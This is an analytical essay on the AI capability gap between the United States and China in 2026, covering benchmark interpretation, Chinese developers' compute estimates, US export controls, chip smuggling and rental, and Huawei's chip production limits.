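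The most quoted evidence of near-parity comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the two models were Opus 4.6, with a rating of 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0.

These are Elo-type ratings, and 2.7% of 1,503 is about 40 points. At that difference, voters would choose Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time. Unlike that win rate, the 2.7% figure is not meaningful, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8%, without changing how often each model wins.

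The 56% also measures voters' preferences, which are only loosely related to the models' ability. When someone asks a question that both models can answer, the vote depends on style, length or layout. A model that solves twice as many research problems gains few votes from this unless voters pose research problems and can judge the answers. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of its index because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

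Taken literally, the percentages show the gap widening rather than closing. The American lead was 0.4% in February 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was compared with DeepSeek's R1, and almost seven times as large 13 months later.

### Unreleased models, long answers and familiar tests

Evaluators can compare only the models they have access to. When K3 came out, RANE (2026) noted that the public rankings did not include Mythos. Including it would raise the level the follower has to reach, so the omission matters a great deal for the forward-looking gap. It matters less for the backward-looking gap, because K3 scored below Mythos Preview, so scaling01's estimate would be the same with or without it.

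Delays before release can distort the backward-looking gap as well. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. If American companies usually hold their models back for six weeks and Chinese companies for two, the real lag is a month longer than the public one. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month. Little is publicly known about how long Chinese developers wait, so this estimate is a guess.

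A second bias comes from the amount of text a model generates while it works. Moonshot ran its launch tests at K3's maximum effort, and a model that writes more before it answers usually scores higher. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Across the whole index, K3 was cheaper, at $0.94 per task compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6. None of this affects whether K3 can do a task, but it does affect how many tasks a company can handle with a fixed stock of chips. On that measure, the lag may be longer than the scores imply.

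Developers can also train their models for widely watched tests. Epoch AI writes that open-weight developers seem to do so more aggressively, and that its index may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models. Clark thought K3's brittleness suggested something similar. Moonshot could not have trained on the tasks in the private office test, so K3's good result there is evidence against the strongest version of this suspicion. But training on similar office tasks would raise the score on a private test too, without making the model better at much else. This would fit K3's strong scores in coding and office work and its weak ones in research mathematics. Distillation could have a similar effect, and a later section examines the evidence for it.

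All three biases probably make Chinese models look closer than they are, though nobody has measured by how much. It would be reasonable to add a month or two to the estimated gap to account for them, but they don't justify dismissing K3's scores.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American releases of autumn 2026

The argument started again on 23 October, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%).

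Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked the model fourth in the world with 55 points. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Opus 5.5 at 58 and three other American models, including GPT-6 Astra, at 53. According to 佘, K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. It used 150 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

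These scores are not comparable with those from July because Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests in between. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reported that K3 scored 57 points in July and 44 in October. The new tests were evidently harder; the model had not become worse. Comparing K3.1 Pro's 55 with K3's original 57 would wrongly suggest that Moonshot had gone backwards.

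OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 in September, so on this index K3.1 Pro was one to two months behind at its launch. The gap in points widened after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. That roughly agrees with the 65 points that Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 in November, ten more than K3.1 Pro's October score. The gap in months grew much less, because K3.1 Pro was still about as good as the American models of September, which were by then two to three months old.

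On Epoch's index, the American models pulled away even faster. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points in November, and Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. K3's September score was almost 17 points lower. At the old rate of 14 points a year, that gap would be 14 months of progress, but by scaling01's comparison, American models had passed K3's level only about nine months earlier. A lag calculated from the old trend is too long when the leader speeds up.

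K3.1 Pro is certainly better than K3, but it is probably further from the frontier than its October ranking implied. It outscored GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra held Epoch's record of 169 points until November. To match that score, Moonshot would have had to add about 12 points to K3 in three months through further training alone, twice what DeepSeek gained with its August revision of V4 Pro. More likely, the extra reinforcement learning helped most with the coding and office tasks that dominate the Artificial Analysis index, and K3.1 Pro probably still lags by several months in general capability.

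## How much computing power Chinese developers can use

Chinese developers lag American ones by only a few months despite having far fewer chips. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Progress, projects that the top five US developers will have an average of 1.37 million B300 equivalents each at the end of 2026, compared with 130,000 for the top five Chinese developers. A B300 equivalent is the computing capacity of one B300, a recent Nvidia chip. The projected ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

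Computing power varies widely among Chinese developers. Pilz and Khan estimate that ByteDance's Seed team has about 350,000 B300 equivalents and DeepSeek about 35,000. If Seed is one of the five developers in the Chinese average, the other four average only 75,000. The typical American developer has four times as much computing power as Seed, 18 times as much as the average of those four, and 39 times as much as DeepSeek.

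Pilz and Khan want tighter export controls, which the Institute for Progress had already argued for in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues. The paper calls large quantities of advanced chips America's main advantage over China. This position could bias an estimate in either direction, because an advocate could present a large gap as proof that the controls work or a small one as proof that they leak. A better reason to treat such figures with caution is that they all come from indirect evidence.

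### Counting chips from outside

Analysts most often estimate computing power by multiplying the estimated number of chips a manufacturer makes by the speed of each chip. They express the total in units of one well-known chip. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. The paper concludes that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei this year.

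That comparison is between manufacturers, but Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so a national total has to include legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is hard to count, though Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* combines all these channels and estimates a total of about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip with about 40% of the B300's speed, so this is roughly 1.1 million B300 equivalents. The five developers in Pilz and Khan's projection would together have 650,000, about three-fifths of the total, which is plausible if the two estimates refer to similar dates.

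ChinaTalk then estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need, and got 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The match between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks, because the second appeared a day after the first, and its author describes the method as less precise and admits to a good deal of guessing.

Company filings can reveal individual contracts. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced a deal for chips in a Norwegian data centre between the British cloud company Nscale and a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Nscale's filings for its US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, although the subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. A B200 is nearly as fast as a B300, so the contract amounts to well under 1% of the compute that Pilz and Khan attribute to Seed. Analysts would need to find many such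 contracts to work out a large company's total stock of chips.

Leaks sometimes help too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing infrastructure with investors for about four hours. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found numerical traces of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300, in recent open-weight models from four Chinese companies. These traces show what kind of chip a developer had, but not how many it had.

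### Huawei's Horinger site and China's electricity

Data centres are too big to hide, so analysts can also study them using satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof indicates how much computing power the building can hold. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of the cooling units, and excluded a group of buildings that had too few to cool dense AI servers. The remaining four buildings can support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred images of moving fans suggested that some of these buildings were already running.

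The images don't show what is inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with chips it had sold about four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs in the three buildings in operation, or 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The method also depends on estimates of Huawei's chip sales, so it isn't a fully independent check on them.

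Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has the equivalent of roughly 32,000 B300s, close to Pilz and Khan's figure for all of DeepSeek. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 450,000, more than their figure for all of Seed. The comparison matters most for very large training runs, which are easier to run on one site than on several. It would be a poor measure of the national gap because China could have many medium-sized sites.

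Horinger is not limited by electricity. Adamson and colleagues note that China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power build-out that could help China narrow the gap in AI. According to the specifications in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), a B300 does nearly twice as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as a 910C. Because power is abundant, a Chinese operator can make up for that difference by using nearly twice as much, but extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips.

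The gap between the United States and China is therefore much smaller in data-centre electricity than in AI compute. ARI's *The Weakest Link* puts electricity use in 2024 at 184–231 terawatt-hours for American data centres and 140 for Chinese ones. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. Both comparisons include data centres that do no AI work, so neither is a good measure of AI compute.

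Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* forecasts that the Horinger site's power will slightly more than double by early 2028, from 170 megawatts to 351, while its compute will grow by only about three-quarters. Cheap electricity could become a larger advantage if American developers run short of power or if China gets many more chips. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

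### What a B300 equivalent leaves out

Analysts usually convert chips by peak arithmetic speed. The specifications collected by Blablová and Rahman show how much this choice matters. Here each chip's figures appear as a share of the B300's:

| Chip | Arithmetic (16-bit) | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nvidia H100 | 40% | 41% | 50% |
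| Huawei Ascend 910C | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 15% | 20% | 22% |

A 910C has 0.3 times the arithmetic speed of a B300 but 0.4 times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. Comparing the two by arithmetic speed therefore underrates the 910C for any job in which the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

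There is no single rate for converting one chip's computing power into another's, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers and each generation supports different number formats. Cottier and Bye count a B300 as 2.5 H100s. Somala and Bye rate the Ascend 950 at half an H100 but a seventh of a B300. At Cottier and Bye's rate, half an H100 would be a fifth of a B300. The difference probably comes from number formats, and it would change an estimate of Huawei's output by 40%.

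Links between chips matter most in training, where thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange partial results. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that any two can communicate at full speed. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and plans systems of 8,192. According to Somala and Bye, full-speed links among that many chips would be impractical, so distant chips in Huawei's design get less bandwidth than close ones. Engineers have to arrange the work so that most traffic stays between nearby chips.

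Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer gets. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers have described as unstable and poorly documented. In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, although its theoretical speed is 76% of the H100's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. These problems make training on Chinese chips more expensive but not impossible. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 without Nvidia hardware.

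### Which ratio answers which question

Pilz and Khan calculate several ratios besides the 10 to 1 between leading developers. The American lead is 11 to 1 when chips are counted by location. It is 8.1 to 1 when they are counted by the home country of the company using them, because chips that ByteDance rents in Norway, for example, then count as Chinese. If the two counts differed in no other way, the chips Chinese companies use abroad would add about a third to what China has at home.

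How much computing power Chinese developers can use is very uncertain. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%. King also projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, an American advantage of more than 20 to 1. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts that advantage at roughly seven to one. The estimates differ partly because King and Wang disagree about the facts and partly because they count different things.

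The ratio by location is the most relevant to national capacity in a crisis, when a government could rely only on chips within its borders. The ratio by user is better for judging what Chinese companies can do now, but it could change quickly because a US rule issued in November 2026 aims to restrict their remote access to advanced chips (Haslam 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*).

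The ratio of computing power between individual developers is the most useful one for judging their ability to train a frontier model. DeepSeek can't train a model on ByteDance's chips, so a country that divides its chips among many companies may have a large total and still be unable to match the biggest American training runs. China's total limits what it could do by pooling its chips, though differences in hardware would make pooling difficult.

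The American lead shrinks to 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth. This ratio is more relevant to serving users, because a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to generate each token. If each of the 66 billion active parameters in MiniMax's M4 takes up one byte, the chips read 66 gigabytes per token. At a B300's bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, this takes about 8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds. M4 is too large for a single chip, but splitting it across several doesn't change the proportion between these times. Users served at the same time share some of the reading, so arithmetic matters more on a busy system.

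The ratio falls because Huawei's chips compare better with American ones on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. If all of China's chips were 910Cs and all of America's were B300s, a ratio of 8 to 1 in arithmetic would be 6 to 1 in memory bandwidth. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, which fits this difference.

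Ratios of computing power between countries don't show how many people can use Chinese models, because American cloud companies also run open-weight Chinese models on American chips, as Bresnick (2026) describes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. The developer gains these users without using any of its own compute.

### How a tenfold gap in compute becomes a lag of months

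Pilz and Khan's totals cover research, training and inference together, and developers rarely publish the split. Published training costs cover only a small part of the total, so they are a poor guide to how much compute a company needs. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its main model of December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which it valued at $5.576 million. Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress that this covered only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. An H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. With 35,000 B300 equivalents and the same efficiency, DeepSeek could now repeat that run in about 32 hours, though its newer models need far more compute.

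The gap in compute for a particular purpose can also be smaller or larger than the gap in chips. Imagine an American developer with 100 units of compute and a Chinese one with 10. If the American developer uses 10% of its compute for its main training run and the Chinese one uses 30%, the American run is only about 3.3 times larger, at 10 units to 3. The Chinese developer then has 7 units left for experiments and customers, while the American one has 90.

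Capability also rises much more slowly than compute, because each further improvement takes a larger multiple of the compute already used. A deficit is therefore easier to understand as a delay. If the leader's effective training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a follower with 1/r as much is behind by

lag in years = ln(r) / ln(g)

Effective compute includes gains from better methods as well as from more chips. Suppose each year the leader's training compute grows fourfold and better methods, which both sides learn, make each operation three times as useful. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold deficit means a lag of about 11 months. The 3.3-fold deficit in the example above means a lag of just under six months.

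These growth rates are assumptions, so the result can't confirm that compute explains the observed lag of several months, but it does show that a tenfold difference in chips is compatible with a lag of about half a year. The lag could be shorter still if Chinese developers also use their compute more efficiently, or avoid some experiments by copying methods that others have already tested. Concentrating scarce chips on one large run means researchers can test fewer new ideas, which may hold back later models.

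## Where the chips come from

A Chinese developer that needs more compute can buy American chips under licence, buy Chinese chips, buy smuggled chips or rent chips in another country. US export controls affect all four routes, including Chinese chips, because the controls also limit what Chinese factories can make. In 2026 Beijing's own import limits also restricted supply.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

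In October 2022 the US government banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the aim was to keep China from developing or running AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips. The rule set limits on both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on link speed and relied on arithmetic speed, which extended the ban to the H800.

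Nvidia then designed the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of memory bandwidth. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025. That week CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argued that such measures "might buy time, but they are not a grand strategy". In July the administration allowed the H20 again, but Beijing refused to let it in.

On 8 December 2025 the administration went further and announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The licensing policy followed in January 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Officials would review each application separately, and the chips would pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them. The administration approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and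 ByteDance.

The latest change restricts the renting of chips. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent advanced American chips in an overseas data centre, such as one in Malaysia, but could not own them there. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to supply such chips to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. The department considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

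According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units, while a B300 counts as about 60,000. A data centre can therefore offer Chinese customers about 760 H200s or 200 B300s without a licence. With 760 H200s, a developer would need five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024. ByteDance rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway, which total about six times the threshold.

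The rule has several openings. The department will decide applications case by case, so it could still approve large rentals. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the largest in the world. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might rent smaller amounts from many unconnected sites. That would be useful for experiments and serving customers, but not for a large training run. Because the rule governs exports, it does not appear to cover chips inside the United States.

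### Licensed imports in 2026

*Where will China get its compute in 2026?* forecast that China would legally import about 230,000 B300 equivalents this year, with an interval from zero to 300,000. An H200 has about 40% of a B300's arithmetic speed, so the central estimate is equivalent to about 575,000 H200s.

Roughly that many chips did reach Hong Kong. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. If "several" means three to five, they had 30,000 to 50,000 H200s between them, equivalent to 12,000 to 20,000 B300s, or 5–9% of the central forecast. Small additional quantities arrived through intermediaries.

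Chinese officials had planned to let in more than that, but far less than the companies wanted. In July they told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. On the mainland, those chips would add more than a third to the compute that Pilz and Khan projected for the five leading Chinese developers.

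Nvidia's accounts fit the small deliveries better than the large stockpile. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 in mainland China a year ago, or $38,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 63,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost more than $20 billion. Nvidia may have sold most of the stockpile in earlier quarters or not yet counted it as sold, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure may have been wrong.

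Imports are unlikely to catch up before the end of the year. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had resigned over ties to a Chinese executive under investigation for chip smuggling. The board reinstated him after 11 days, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Huang has long argued for selling to China, but even if Nvidia resumes shipments, Beijing would still have to let the chips in.

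The RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules, could become the larger legal import. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If each card has a tenth of an H200's arithmetic speed, which is only a guess, the order would equal about 120,000 B300s. Graphics cards usually lack the fast links that large training runs need, so the buyers probably want them mainly for inference.

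### Smuggling and rental abroad

Chinese companies are paying very high prices for chips outside official channels. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices are strong evidence of a shortage, but they come from a single anonymous source and don't show how many servers are sold.

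Documented smuggling cases are smaller than the estimates of total smuggling. Fortune has put the scandal around the American server maker Super Micro at $2.5 billion, or about 66,000 H200s at $38,000 each (26,000 B300 equivalents). The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that Nanos, Patel and Sherman believe reached China would be worth tens of billions of dollars. Most smuggling may go undetected, but the larger figure is still an estimate.

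The case over which Huang lost the job for 11 days involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips into China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps further. American and Singaporean authorities have not said how many chips are missing. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the amount of smuggling depends partly on how willing the US government is to stop it.

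Rental is probably the largest of the foreign routes. By Pilz and Khan's ratios, the chips that Chinese companies use abroad add about a third to what China has at home. Combined with ChinaTalk's total of 1.1 million B300 equivalents for all channels, this implies that Chinese companies use about 275,000 B300 equivalents abroad. The November rule threatens this supply, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences.

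### Chips from Huawei

Huawei is the main domestic supplier. Somala and Bye project that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If all of them were Ascend 950s, Huawei's latest series, they would match the computing power of 210,000 to 300,000 Nvidia B300s, depending on the number format used for the conversion. McGuire forecast a million Huawei chips for 2026, and 2 million under assumptions he considered very generous. Under those generous assumptions, Huawei's output would be about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, which is also Somala and Bye's estimate. It would be an even smaller percentage of total US output, because Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips.

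Some of Huawei's chips contain dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. A die is the small rectangle of silicon, cut from a larger wafer, that becomes a processor. US rules forbid Chinese companies to have advanced AI dies made at foreign factories, but TSMC illicitly produced nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A 910B contains one such die and a 910C contains two. If every die had worked and gone into a finished chip, they would have equaled about 450,000 B300 equivalents. In response, the United States told chip factories in January 2025 to presume that advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves designers in countries such as China fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

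The table compares the routes. Its figures mix stocks with yearly flows, and measured quantities with projections, so they cannot be added together.

| Route | Quantity | B300 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s in use on the mainland | 30,000–50,000 | 12,000–20,000 |
| Licensed H200s in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | about 240,000 |
| Super Micro smuggling case | $2.5 billion | about 26,000, if all were H200s |
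| Rental abroad | no direct count | about 275,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (projection) | 1.5 million chips | 210,000–300,000 |
| TSMC's dies for Huawei, 2023–2024 | nearly 3 million dies | at most 450,000 |

### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

Huawei designs its chips, but other companies have to make the parts. The first obstacle is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to project a circuit's pattern onto a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses older machines whose light has a much longer wavelength. To print finer lines than these machines can produce in one pass, SMIC splits the pattern into several parts and prints them separately. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that this had left SMIC stuck at "7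 nanometres", a manufacturing generation that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. More powerful chips are possible at 7 nanometres, but each further gain is harder.

Extra printing steps also create more chances for errors, and this lowers the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. AI processors are large. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 55% of dies with an area of 6 square centimetres would work. With 0.2 defects, only 30% would, so the factory would have to process almost twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. SMIC does not publish its yields. Manufacturers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, which is one reason why yield is hard to estimate from outside.

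A working die still needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have had 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910C chips, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it lacked memory. If that estimate is right, better lithography would not have produced more chips that year. Huawei has since announced its own memory for the Ascend 950 series. Whether the projection of 1.5 million chips comes true may depend on how much of this memory Huawei's suppliers can make.

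The last bottleneck is software. AI models run on kernels, small programs that tell a chip how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers have spent years tuning kernels for Nvidia's chips. They have to rewrite many of these for Ascend chips, and a poor kernel leaves much of the processor idle. This is the one bottleneck that Chinese developers can ease on their own, because a company that publishes good kernels saves every other Ascend user the work of writing them.

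### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's chips

Huawei published specifications for its next chips in September 2025. The series has two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which share a processor but have different memory:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 8.0 |
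| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |

McGuire points out that the 950 series is less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C, and suspects that Huawei could not make anything better in China at scale. McGuire also suspects that TSMC produced most or even all of the dies in earlier Ascend chips. The first chip on Huawei's roadmap that is better than Nvidia's H200 is the Ascend 960, planned for the end of 2027. McGuire calculates that by then Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's, up from five times in 2025.

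The drop in total processing performance from 12,000 to 8,000 overstates the decline. The 910C performs about 750 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the 950 performs about 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 950 scores lower because the measure counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. But developers now run many models in 8-bit formats that the 910C does not support, and the 950 may well be faster for those models. The 950DT also has a quarter more memory bandwidth than the 910C. Compared with the B300, the 950DT has less than a seventh of the processing performance but half the bandwidth, which makes it much better for generating text than for training.

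Even on McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 of its planned 8,192-chip systems by 2027, using its entire output of chips. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its 72-chip racks in the same period.

### What developers use Chinese chips for

Inference on Chinese chips now works at commercial scale. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the live traffic for V4.1-Flash, TechNode reported. DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run the model on them. MiniMax runs M4 on the 950DT. DeepSeek did not say what share of its users the Ascend chips serve or what each answer costs, so its statement shows that the chips are good enough to serve the model, but not that they are as cheap as Nvidia's. The statement is also evidence that Huawei can produce the 950 series, though it gives little indication of how many.

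Inference is easier to move than training because a company can do it gradually. It can divide its users among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. Engineers also need kernels only for the steps that produce an answer. In training, thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, and one faulty chip or slow link can delay all the others. The software must also calculate how to change each parameter, and small numerical errors can build up until the run fails.

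Several companies have nevertheless trained large models on Chinese chips, including Meituan with LongCat 2.0. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported using 30% of their theoretical speed. That is a respectable result for a mixture-of-experts model, which needs a lot of communication between chips, but Huawei could draw on the engineers who had designed the hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failed attempts to train it on Ascend chips. The traces of Blackwell chips in recent models from four Chinese companies suggest that many developers still prefer Nvidia for training when they can get it.

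Chinese officials seem to share this view of the hardware. In July they offered companies H200s for training and told them to favour Chinese chips for inference. They would have had little reason to allow any H200s if they had considered Ascend chips an adequate substitute for training.

### Whether the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance

McGuire regards Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire attributes most of the difference to the shortage of chips. Chan blames limited capital as well as export controls, especially for start-ups. The $35 billion order for graphics cards suggests that McGuire's explanation fits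 the three largest groups better, since they can evidently find the money when chips are available. That evidence doesn't apply to companies like Moonshot or Z.ai, whose budgets are much smaller.

Critics reply that a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and that their money and engineering help Huawei improve. Huang said in April that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but DeepSeek's work is an example of what Huang fears. A company with as many Nvidia chips as it wanted would have had less reason to write and publish code for Ascend.

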